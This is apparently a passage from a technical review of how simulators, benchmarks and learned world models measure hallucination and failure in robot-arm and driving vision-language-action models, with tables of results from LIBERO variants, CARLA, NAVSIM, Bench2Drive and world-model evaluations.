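The simulators for robot arms were built to measure skill, and none of the four below reports a hallucination rate. Ravens has ten tasks in which a robot rearranges objects on a table, and gives partial credit. LIBERO, the usual test for VLAs, defines each goal as a statement that a program can check, such as "the bowl is on the plate". A standard run has 2,000 trials across four groups of ten tasks.

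Leading models now score above 98% on LIBERO, partly because its test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-X*, therefore built a harder version with new training data. SIMPLER, introduced in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), recreates particular real robots and their surroundings so that researchers can compare simulated and real results.

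| Simulator | Contents | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Ravens | Ten tabletop rearrangement tasks | Partial credit for progress |
| LIBERO | Tabletop and kitchen tasks with fixed starting positions | Goal reached within a step limit |
| LIBERO-X | 600 training tasks in 100 scenes, and five levels of test | Goal reached within 1.1 times the average human time |
| SIMPLER | Copies of specific real robot setups | Success, compared with the real robot's |

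### Moved objects and reworded instructions

LIBERO-X has five levels, each of which keeps the changes from the level before and adds another. Level 1 shifts objects slightly, and level 2 shifts them further. Level 3 rearranges the scene, for example by swapping the target with another object. Level 4 changes colours, textures and sizes and adds unfamiliar objects and lookalikes. Level 5 rewords the instruction without changing its meaning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 2,520 human demonstrations and measured the percentage of trials in which each succeeded.

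| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.2 | 53.2 | 36.0 | 24.1 | 18.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 43.3 | 32.9 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| X-VLA | 30.1 | 22.6 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| π0 | 29.4 | 21.9 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29.0 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |

(GR00T already has a newer version, N1.7, which appears in the tests below.)

Rearranging the scene lowered the average success rate the most, by 12.7 points. Rewording lowered it by only 3.3 points, but the rate had already fallen to 11.5%, so this was more than a quarter of the remaining successes. Unfamiliar objects were especially hard. At level 4, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of trials with lookalikes and 7.2% of trials with objects that were not in its training data.

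Two other extensions of LIBERO help explain why such scores fall. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), models that scored above 90% on the ordinary test fell to 0.0% under changes to objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. They still made grasping movements when the experimenters replaced the target with an irrelevant object. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the experimenters changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, and the model still carried out the original task in nearly every trial. Both results suggest that the models had memorised movements for a familiar layout.

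### When the named object is absent

LIBERO-X always includes the object that the instruction names, so it can't show whether a robot would stay still if that object were missing. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks that share one kitchen layout. The paper checked whether the robot completed any of the ten tasks, touched something, or moved its arm at least 5 cm. A robot that did none of these counted as not having started.

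When the instruction named an absent object, the fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 started moving in all 200 trials and completed some task in the kitchen in 63.5% of them. With instructions such as "eat the cream cheese", the fine-tuned version completed a task in 61.0% of trials and NVIDIA's own version did so in 73.0%, and both moved in every trial. With an empty instruction, all six models tested moved in every trial, and five of them completed a task in 30.5% to 94.0% of trials.

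When the instruction named another feasible task in the same kitchen, the two GR00T models completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of trials, so they were not ignoring language. *LIBERO-Plus* found otherwise, probably because the layout of its scenes alone reveals the task. In LIBERO-Goal, a model has to use the instruction to choose among ten tasks. But it never learns to attempt none of them, because every training example pairs an instruction with a demonstration of somebody doing it. Some developers also cut the parts of demonstrations in which the robot is still.

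Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the six models from moving. It also cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small model, from 75.5% to 1.0% on ordinary instructions. Jang and colleagues then fine-tuned GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty, vague or random letters. It no longer completed tasks for these inputs, but it still moved in every trial with an absent object. The model had learned to recognise text that didn't look like an instruction, but had not learned to check the scene. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, which is to train on instructions that name absent objects with "stay still" as the correct action, and reports that this closes part of the gap.

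Soh and Lim's definitions do not fit these trials well. If a robot is told to fetch a missing object and puts a bottle on a rack instead, it breaks no physical constraint, so its movement is not an action hallucination. The movement counts as a plan hallucination because the robot doesn't reach the goal, but standing still would count as one for the same reason. Soh and Lim avoid this problem by considering mainly tasks that have a solution. For impossible tasks, the share of trials in which the robot never starts is a more useful measure.

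### A failed trial has many possible causes

A model that fails an impossible task has not necessarily refused it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight models with instructions that contained a false or impossible premise. It paired each trial with one in which the same model received a valid instruction from the same starting position. For one kind of premise, it replaced an object named in the instruction with one that was absent or impossible to identify, and left the scene unchanged. The table gives results for five of the models.

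| Model | Valid instruction: success | Absent object: original task completed | Absent object: approach to original target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 79.0% | 94.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 93.8% | 78.5% | 94.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 76.8% | 91.6% |
| π0-FAST | 77.3% | 45.2% | 90.7% |
| OpenVLA | 81.8% | 32.0% | 88.1% |

The last column shows how much closer the gripper got to the original target after the false instruction, as a percentage of how much closer it got after the valid one. If it moved 30 cm closer after the valid instruction and 27 cm closer after the false one, the figure is 90%. On average, OpenVLA's gripper still went most of the way to an object that nobody had asked for, although OpenVLA seems the most cautious of the five by task completion alone.

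Hou and colleagues call this "Failed Persistence". Across every type of false premise, they examined trials in which a model failed after succeeding with the valid instruction. The average approach was still 59% to 74%, and the movements shrank by only 13% to 37%. They also report that the first 20 steps resembled the normal ones, but this is weaker evidence. Their formula would give a motionless arm a score of about 78% if the normal arm had moved steadily for 5 cm, because both would still be near the starting point.

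Failures on possible tasks are just as hard to interpret. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) reviewed 180 failures from real and simulated trials and classified each by the earliest error that led to it. Misaligned grasps accounted for 32%, badly timed releases for 18% and gradual drift for 15%. In another 10%, the robot didn't follow the instruction, as when one told to put a sponge in a pot began cleaning a dish. Perception errors accounted for 9%, but a misaligned grasp can also start with a wrong estimate of the object's position, so adding up the categories wouldn't give a hallucination rate.

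Failures may come from the test setup rather than the model. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, reran published tests and found that using the wrong source for the robot's own position lowered X-VLA's success on LIBERO from 97.8% to 42%. Mistaking absolute positions for changes in position gave 0%. When Wang and colleagues relaxed their time limits, success rates rose and then levelled off. They suggested "perceptual hallucinations or logic errors" as causes of the remaining failures, but their success rates can't distinguish these causes from a clumsy grasp.

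### Can anyone verify physical reasoning?

*Position* (Chen, Manchester and Chen, 2026) argues that success rates can't show whether a VLA reasons about physics. A model may lift a cup because it understands how weight and friction affect the grip, or because the scene resembles its training data. Its failures are equally ambiguous. A test object may also be absent from the robot's demonstrations but familiar from the pretraining images, so success with it doesn't prove that the model can handle something new.

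The criticism of success rates is convincing, and the results on LIBERO's extensions support it. The claim in the paper's full title, that these models "cannot be verified" to perform physical reasoning, is broader than its argument, which Chen and colleagues limit to current test methods. They also propose better ones. An evaluator could change the words while keeping the objects and their positions fixed, or change an object's weight or friction while keeping the words fixed. With the instruction "lift the heavier cup", the evaluator could separately record whether the robot chose the right cup and whether it adjusted its grip. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) similarly varies one ability at a time and keeps a task's other demands as constant as possible.

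Chen and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that benchmarks exclude infeasible and contradictory instructions. That is already partly out of date, because the tests by Hou and colleagues in September and Jang and colleagues in October include both infeasible actions and absent objects. Chen and colleagues also point out that still images with captions can't teach a model how heavy or slippery things are. This is a good reason to doubt that pretraining alone provides that knowledge, but the argument is weaker for VLAs because they also learn from robot demonstrations, which record what happens when a gripper closes on an object.

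### Does simulated success predict real success?

SIMPLER gives the best evidence that simulated success can predict real success. It tested the same models in the simulator and on real robots and found a strong correlation between their success rates. The simulator ranked all the models correctly on every task but one.

Two measures compare simulated and real success rates. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each model, the evaluator finds every other model that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real success rate between the model and any of these. MMRV is the average of these differences over all the models.

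Suppose three models succeed in 80%, 75% and 30% of real trials. If the simulator swaps the ranks of the first two, MMRV is (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or 3.3 points. If it swaps the last two, MMRV is (0 + 45 + 45)/3, or 30 points. Spearman correlation is 0.5 in both cases because it considers only the order, although the second mistake could lead a developer to choose a much worse model. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends using all three measures and warns that Pearson correlation is unstable when the models have similar real success rates.

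SIMPLER's results apply to the robots and scenes that it copies. According to *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*, it does not support models that use a camera on the robot's wrist, and later work found that it failed to predict the performance of recent general-purpose VLAs. (Some newer substitutes for real trials use learned video models, which have problems of their own.)

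Zhang and colleagues' November 2025 comparison seems to test this question further, since it covers four models, a simulator and a real two-armed robot called ALOHA. The real robot's tasks were cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. The table gives average success.

| Model | Familiar positions | New positions | New objects and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
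| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

(ACT takes no instructions, so it isn't a VLA. Many of the underlying results, such as 87%, are impossible with the stated 50 trials per task, so the real number of trials must sometimes have been different.)

The researchers tested only π0 and OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, using a single arm and coloured cubes. With the cubes in their usual positions, π0 picked up the right one in 60% to 80% of trials and OpenVLA-OFT never did. Neither model stacked the cubes. π0 did better than OpenVLA-OFT both in simulation and on the real robot, but with only two models the rankings would match half the time by chance, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1 if the models' scores differ in both settings. The tasks, robots and training also differed between the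 two settings. The study is useful evidence about real performance, but it can't show how well simulation predicts that performance.

OpenVLA-OFT's results give a reason to be careful with LIBERO scores. The model had reached 97.1% on LIBERO but scored 13.0% on the real tasks. Part of that gap may come from training, because Zhang and colleagues trained π0 and ACT separately for each task but trained OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B on all the tasks together. The real tasks were also much harder than most of LIBERO's.

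*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* concludes that ordinary simulators predict real performance only weakly unless researchers calibrate them to a particular robot. The survey bases this on other researchers' correlations and includes no new robot trials, so the evidence is less direct than its evidence on common practice in the field, which is a strong count of what 582 papers report. It also found that many real-robot studies run only 10 to 20 trials per task, which leaves wide confidence intervals around the results that simulators are supposed to predict.

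## What do driving simulators reveal that recordings cannot?

Driving simulators can show how one hallucination leads to further mistakes.

Suppose a car is approaching a green light when its VLA reports a pedestrian who isn't there. The car brakes and stops halfway over the line as the light turns red. Careful drivers rarely end up in that position, so the model's training data probably contains few similar views, and the model may well make another mistake. A simulator can show any later mistakes, but a recording of the same street can't, because it has no frames from that position.

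Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe a similar "snowball effect", in which a car that drives slightly too slowly misses a green light, waits and eventually runs out of time. They suggest this as a possible mechanism but did not measure it. Nguyen and colleagues measured how quickly a car can fall behind. Besides the false pedestrian described earlier, they inserted a false sentence about a stationary car into Alpamayo v1.5's reasoning, repeating it at every step. The vehicle Alpamayo was driving was 2.1 m behind its normal position after two seconds, 10.2 m after four and 20.1 m after 5.9. A brief hallucination would probably delay the car less than this persistent one.

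### What each simulator represents

HighwayEnv simulates simple traffic from above, with cars as rectangles moving along lanes. Researchers often turn the cars' positions and speeds into text for a language model. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a text-based driver, DiLu, which also receives descriptions of similar situations from its memory. Another model turns DiLu's answer into an action such as "accelerate".

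SUMO simulates the flow of many vehicles through a road network. CARLA simulates three-dimensional streets with cameras, other sensors and vehicle physics. SUMO can supply traffic for a simulator that renders images. *DriveHierarchy*, for example, uses SUMO to control the background traffic and CARLA to produce the view from the tested car.

NAVSIM gives the model camera images from real recordings. The model outputs a path for the next four seconds, and a program calculates where that path would have taken the car. NAVSIM produces no new images, and other road users move as they did in the recording.

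| Simulator | What the model usually receives | Hallucinations it can trigger | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv | Text or numbers about nearby cars | Inventing, misplacing or ignoring a car in the description | Errors in reading an image |
| SUMO | Text or numbers about traffic | The same errors, in busier traffic | Errors in reading an image |
| CARLA | Rendered images | Invented and missed objects, and later errors that follow from them | Errors caused by details that only real images have |
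| NAVSIM | Real images | Invented and missed objects in real scenes | Errors after the first path, and other drivers' reactions |

Text input makes hallucination easier to study because a blurred image can't be the cause when a model brakes for a car that isn't in its description. But good results in HighwayEnv are no evidence that the model can recognise a pedestrian in a camera image.

### The CARLA driving score

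CARLA's public competition, the Leaderboard, scores each route as R × P. R is the percentage of the route that the car completes, and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current formula:

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. The previous version, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied a factor pⱼ for every infraction:

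P = Π pⱼ^nⱼ

| Infraction | c in version 2.1 | p in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Taking too long over a scenario | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Driving too slowly | Up to 0.40 | Down to 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 |

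Suppose a car completes 80% of a route, hits one pedestrian and runs one red light. Under version 2.1, P is 1/(1 + 1.0 + 0.4), or 0.417, and the driving score is 33.3. Under version 2.0, P is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, and the score is 28. (CARLA's sample output shows a penalty factor of 0.8 for one red light, which matches neither formula.)

CARLA changed its scoring formula in March 2025 because competitors had found they could score higher by stopping early. Under version 2.0, a car that ran a red light in every tenth of the route would score 100 × 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8, if it finished, but 30 × 0.7³, or 10.3, if it stopped after 30%. A car that stopped for an imaginary obstacle could therefore score higher than one that kept going. Under version 2.1, the car that runs red lights scores 13.6 if it stops after 30% and 20 if it finishes.

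Both formulas measure only the consequences of hallucination. An invented pedestrian lowers the score if it makes the car slow, late or unable to finish, and missing a real one lowers it if the car hits them. The results can look odd, since under either formula a car that hits a pedestrian but otherwise drives perfectly scores 50, while one that stops forever for an imaginary pedestrian 40% of the way along the route scores at most 40.

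### NAVSIM's score

As Wang and colleagues set it out, NAVSIM's basic score for a path is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays in the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a 0 for either makes the whole score 0. TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time to avoid a collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

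Suppose the model stops for an imaginary pedestrian on an empty road. If it stops almost at once but smoothly, EP is close to 0 and the other terms are 1, so the score is about 7/12, or 0.58. If it brakes so hard that C is also 0, the score is about 5/12, or 0.42. If the car hits a real pedestrian, NC and the score are both 0.

That order makes sense, but the score probably leaves out the main danger of phantom braking, a crash from behind. The car behind repeats its recorded movement, so it can't brake in response, and NC counts only collisions for which the tested car is at fault.

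An extended version adds checks for driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping. It also cancels a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule.

### Bench2Drive and Bench2ADVLM

Bench2Drive has 220 CARLA routes, each about 150 metres long with one dangerous situation. The routes cover 44 kinds of situation, including merging, overtaking and emergency braking. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the training set has 2 million labelled frames from 10,000 short clips. The two main measures are the driving score, which uses the older multiplying penalty, and the success rate, which is the share of routes completed without an infraction.

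VLMs that answer in words can't steer a car directly, so *BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, August 2025) adds a second model, a translator, that turns the driving VLM's description of what the car should do into steering, throttle and brake commands. The translators were LLaMA-3-8B and LLaVA-1.5-13B, and each either wrote control values or chose them from a fixed list. The researchers ran four driving VLMs on the 220 Bench2Drive routes and averaged the results over ten repetitions. They also had the models steer two small robot vehicles, Jetbot and LIMO, along the lanes of a miniature road layout.

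| Driving VLM | Success rate in CARLA | Driving score in CARLA | Completed runs, Jetbot | Completed runs, LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 5.0% to 10.5% | 37.3 to 42.1 | 46% | 42% |
| Dolphins | 2.7% to 10.0% | 33.6 to 38.6 | 34% | 30% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 5.0% to 10.0% | 32.9 to 39.9 | 60% | 60% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% to 13.0% | 40.1 to 43.8 | 82% | 86% |

The ranges cover the four translator settings. When the translator chose from a fixed list, switching it from LLaMA to LLaVA lowered Dolphins' success rate from 10.0% to 2.7%. When LLaMA wrote its own values, the four driving VLMs differed by less than three points. The benchmark results therefore depend heavily on the translator, and a crash may have little to do with what the driving VLM reported.

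The test on robot vehicles is some evidence that OmniDrive's lead is real, but it was much easier than driving in city traffic because it covered only lane following, without interaction between vehicles.

All four VLMs are now old, and newer systems do far better on the same routes. Wang and colleagues list SimLingo, a driving VLA, with a driving score of 86.0 and a success rate of 67.3%. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports 87.0 and 72.0% for a driving network combined with a vision-language module. That system still failed or broke a rule on more than a quarter of the routes, which the driving score alone would partly hide. Both systems also learned from a stronger simulated expert than many earlier systems did, so the improvement isn't all due to better models.

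### The same models with and without feedback

Zhang and colleagues don't report open-loop scores for their four VLMs, but other studies have tested models both open-loop and closed-loop. The usual open-loop measure for Bench2Drive is the average distance between the model's path and the expert's over two seconds, as *iPad* (2025) describes. Wang and colleagues compared this distance with driving scores for seven driving networks. UniAD had the smallest distance, 0.73 m, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had a distance of 0.92 m and the highest driving score, 65.9. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and driving score, although their published figures give −0.14. A useful measure would have a correlation close to −1, since a smaller distance should go with better driving.

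NAVSIM's score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score across eight driving networks. Of its individual components, progress correlated best, at 0.83. Collision avoidance reached only 0.45, partly because all eight networks scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it.

The main exception was SafeDrive, which ranked third in NAVSIM and fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. Their data don't support this well. They say the Bench2Drive scores they used leave out slow-driving penalties. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM (84.3) than VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), the two networks that overtook it in Bench2Drive.

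For VLMs, the best comparison is in *DriveHierarchy*, which scored 15 models on questions and then had them drive in 100 simulated scenarios. Models that answered better usually drove better, but there were large exceptions. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-27B had almost the same question score (49.6 and 49.5), but their driving scores were 3.5 and 12.6. ReasonDrive was twelfth on the questions and fourth at driving. (*DriveHierarchy* has its own driving score, so these numbers aren't comparable with CARLA's.)

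The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on selected types of question, without any driving practice.

| Training questions | Change in question score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9 |
| Counting across cameras and relative positions | +0.4 | 5.2 |
| Distances and locating objects | +2.1 | 4.9 |
| Predicting what road users will do | +7.1 | 4.6 |
| All of these | +20.9 | 8.0 |

Every kind of training improved driving, which is stronger evidence of a link between question scores and driving than a correlation across different models. But among the three separate training sets, the one that raised the question score most improved driving least. Some of the gain may come from something common to all the training, such as practice at answering in the required format.

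### What caused the crash?

A crash score records that the car hit something, but not why. The model may have missed the object, swerved to avoid an imaginary one, or understood the scene and steered badly. Bench2Drive's scores for separate skills help only a little in identifying the cause. *CLEAR* (2026) lists the driving network VAD with an emergency-braking score of 18.6%, but that score doesn't distinguish between failing to notice an obstacle and braking too late.

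Comparing what a model reports with the simulator's record can help narrow down the cause. *Bench2Drive-VL* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does this while a VLM drives. Its program, DriveCommenter, reads the true state of the simulation and writes correct answers to the questions the VLM receives, such as which objects matter and whether the car needs to brake. It can do this even when the car has left the road, a situation that question sets based on expert driving seldom include. The scoring also gives dangerous inventions more weight than harmless ones. An extra object can have a weight of 0.25 in an ordinary list but 1.5 in a list of vehicles that might hit the car.

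The table gives results for three small VLMs, each using camera images and answering most questions separately. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Important objects | Vehicles that might hit the car | Need to brake | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.4 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.8 | 6.0 | 27.8 | 37.5 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.5 | 3.0 | 58.4 | 29.9 |

InternVL3-2B was the best at answering whether to brake but the worst at driving. This comparison is unreliable because every VLM's success rate was either 0% or 20%, which suggests that the test used very few routes, perhaps five. Impossible routes or a faulty controller probably don't explain the VLMs' failures, because DriveCommenter scored 100 for driving, apparently through the same controls.

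If the VLM gives no valid speed instruction, the car keeps its current speed. This design choice could make a refusal look like a missed object, because if the model answered "I can't see the road", the car would drive into whatever was ahead.

Nguyen and colleagues made attribution easier by putting only one important object or road feature in each scene. Three language models compared the VLA's written reasoning with the simulator's record, and their majority verdicts agreed almost perfectly with a person's (Cohen's kappa above 0.94). When a pedestrian was in the car's lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, ORION mentioned the pedestrian 25.4% of the time and invented something 59.8% of the time. For Alpamayo v1.5, the figures were 75.8% and 17.7%. If ORION crashed in such a scene, an evaluator might blame either an invention or an omission, depending on which they counted.

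Even when the false statement is known, it may not have caused the movement, as ORION's response to meaningless text showed earlier. When Nguyen and colleagues told ORION that a pedestrian was blocking the lane and it should stop, it drove at 8.2 metres per second, faster than its normal 6.5.

The false text "road is clear, accelerate" in Alpamayo v1.5's reasoning had the intended effect when a real pedestrian was in the middle of the lane, and the car hit the pedestrian in three of four runs. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. A false statement seems to matter most when the real obstacle is hard to see, although each condition had only four runs.

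The clearest case of a hallucination stopping a car occurred on an empty suburban road, where Alpamayo's reasoning described speed bumps and animals that weren't there and the car never finished the route. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear, the car finished every time. The invented obstacles probably caused the failures, but the instruction to accelerate could also explain the improvement. Removing only the false claims would be a cleaner test.

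Bench2Drive-VL provides another way to separate causes, because an evaluator can replace any of the VLM's answers with the correct one. If a car repeatedly crashes when it uses its own list of objects but drives safely when given the true list, errors in its list probably caused the crashes. If it crashes with either list, the problem is more likely to be planning or control. The evaluator would need several runs with each list, since Wang and colleagues report that the same model's driving score varies by about five points between runs.

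None of these experiments establishes what share of crashes starts with a hallucination.

### Rendered streets and scripted hazards

CARLA's images look different from real ones, which may explain some of the speed bumps Alpamayo hallucinated. But unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation for hallucination, because ORION was trained on CARLA images and still hallucinated far more than Alpamayo in scenes with pedestrians.

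Training in the simulator can also make a test too easy. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) points out that models tested on Bench2Drive have seen the test towns during training. A good score may depend partly on having trained in the same towns.

*DriveE2E* (2025) brings CARLA closer to real traffic by rebuilding 15 real junctions and replaying 800 traffic scenes recorded there. The movements are realistic, but the images are rendered and the other road users don't react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes for an imaginary pedestrian, the car behind keeps to its recorded path. Simulators that generate video with a learned model could offer realistic images that change with the car's actions, but those models can hallucinate too.

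Scripted road users are a problem even when they react. Every Bench2Drive route contains a dangerous situation, so a model that always expects danger is always right. The routes therefore show little about how often a model would brake unnecessarily on an ordinary street. Nguyen and colleagues' scenes are better for measuring this because they include empty roads and pedestrians who will have cleared the lane before the car arrives.

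A simulator also contains only what someone has put into it. A bus-shelter poster of a life-size person might make a model brake on a real street, but CARLA can't reveal this unless a developer adds such a poster. NAVSIM's recordings may include such things by chance, though only for four seconds at a time.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find new dangers by asking the tested VLM what it saw, what might happen next and what it should do. Another model combined the answers into a description, and a program used it to build a new scene. They made 220 scenes this way, and driving scores fell by about 14% on average according to their tables (their text gives 26.1%). The method probably works best for dangers that the VLM can already describe. The new scene will probably omit a cyclist that the VLM overlooked, and it may include one that the VLM invented.

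## Can a simulator that is itself a learned model be trusted?

A world model can substitute for a driving simulator or a robot laboratory. Its video is only a prediction, so a test can give a wrong result even when the model being tested makes no mistake.

### How the loop works

Researchers call the model being tested a policy, meaning whatever chooses the actions, such as a VLA. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, describe the loop for a robot arm:

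1. The world model starts with five frames, one fixed reference frame and the four most recent ones.
2. The policy receives the current frame and the instruction, and proposes the next eight movements.
3. The world model generates eight frames showing the result.
4. The last four of these become the "most recent" frames, and the loop repeats.

Only the policy receives the instruction, so the world model generates video from the images and movements. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

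*WorldLens* (2025) describes the same loop for a car. The planner's control signal moves the car, and the world model generates the view from its new position. The test ends when the car reaches its destination, hits something or leaves the road.

### Why developers want it

Real-world tests are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,500 trials of the robot model OpenVLA took 100 hours of human work. Ordinary simulators are easier to run, but somebody has to build every object in them. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adds that making the simulated images match a real robot's camera images can take months.

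A world model can also show events that are too rare to record. The driverless-car operator Waymo (2026) generates camera and lidar data for situations such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. It can also change the car's actions in a recorded drive, for example to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Other road users can also react to the car. *CausalDrive* (2026) reports fewer unrealistic "ghost" collisions than in tests where traffic repeats a recording.

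Some tests are too dangerous to run first on a real robot. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into images of a robot's table and used a world model to simulate what the robot would do. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. This is probably the safest use of a world model, because a real test can confirm each fault it reveals, but the method can't rule out faults that the world model fails to show.

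### How a false video changes the result

A simulator's hallucination can make a policy look better or worse than it is.

| Error in the video | A bad policy looks safe | A good policy looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| An object vanishes | A pedestrian disappears just before the car would have hit her | A mug disappears from a firm grasp |
| An object appears | A mug appears in the gripper after a missed grasp | A car appears in the lane, too close to avoid |
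| A contact has the wrong result | The gripper closes beside the mug, and the mug rises anyway | The mug slips out of a firm grasp |
| The video ignores the action | The car stops although the policy kept its speed | The car rolls on although the policy braked |

Researchers have documented several of these errors. *ProWorld* (2026) compares videos from several world models after about 20 seconds and finds disappearing objects and misplaced grasps. In one of Choromanski and colleagues' videos, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. In *MiraBench* (2026), the video model Wan2.2 received a description of a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but generated a video of the robot lifting it cleanly. *MiraBench* attributes this tendency, which it calls optimism bias, to training videos in which most attempts succeed.

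In a closed loop, the policy acts on the simulator's false frames. If the simulator shows the mug rising after a missed grasp, the policy carries on to the shelf. Ma and colleagues followed generated videos for 40 seconds and found that those from general-purpose video models often started plausibly, but later the viewpoint drifted or one object turned into another.

### HaWMPO's four measures

Chen and colleagues wanted to train a policy inside a world model without rewarding it for hallucinated successes. They had the world model generate eight-frame clips from recorded actions and scored each clip in four ways.

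| Measure | How it works | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Depth accuracy | Compares estimated distances in the generated and recorded frames | Objects in the wrong place |
| Image quality | Rates the generated frames alone for blur, noise and similar faults | Poor pictures |
| Motion agreement | Compares the paths of movement in the two videos, allowing for differences in timing | An arm or object that moves wrongly |
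| Feature similarity | Compares numerical descriptions of the two sets of frames from the image model DINOv3 | Objects that vanish or change |

They rescale each measure to a value q between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The clip's hallucination score is

h = 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄)/4

Image quality had almost no correlation with the other three measures, and in places the correlation was slightly negative. To check the measures against human judgement, the researchers used 50 clips from the LIBERO simulator, 18 of which people had marked as hallucinated.

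| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Image quality alone | 0.31 |
| Motion agreement alone | 0.89 |
| Depth accuracy alone | 0.89 |
| Feature similarity alone | 0.91 |
| Trained detector | 0.94 |

The 95% confidence interval for image quality is 0.14 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the better-looking clips in this small set were more likely to be hallucinated.

Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody should use image quality to judge hallucination, but image quality makes up a quarter of their own hallucination score. Suppose a sharp clip shows the arm moving the wrong way and gets 0.9 for depth, 1.0 for image quality, 0.3 for motion and 0.8 for features. A blurred but faithful clip gets 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The sharp clip's hallucination score is 0.25 and the blurred clip's is 0.275, so the faithful clip is rated slightly more hallucinated.

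The three useful measures need a recording of what really happened, and no such recording exists once a policy does something new, as closed-loop tests are meant to allow. The trained detector avoids this problem by estimating h from the generated frames, the actions and two earlier images. Its lead over the single measures is too small to be reliable with 50 clips, and the human check covered only LIBERO.

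During training, the detector's score H reduces the policy's reward from R to (1 − αH)R, where α sets the size of the penalty. On a real humanoid robot, the resulting policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for a policy trained in a world model without the penalty, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### WorldArena and the look of a video

The measures in *HaWMPO* are revised versions of some from *WorldArena*, a benchmark that Shang, Li and colleagues published in February 2026. They scored videos from 14 world models with 16 measures in six groups: visual quality, motion, consistency, physics, three-dimensional accuracy and response to instructions. They then rescaled the measures and averaged them into one score out of 100.

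That score had a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings of the videos. Its correlation with how well the world models worked as planners for a simulated robot was only 0.36. Google's Veo 3.1 scored 0.66 for image quality but 0.12 for moving the arm along the correct path, while Ctrl-World, a model built for robots, scored 0.35 and 0.48. Part of the difference has a simple cause, since Ctrl-World received the robot's movements and Veo 3.1 had only a written instruction to work from. (*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) adds touch sensing and real robots.)

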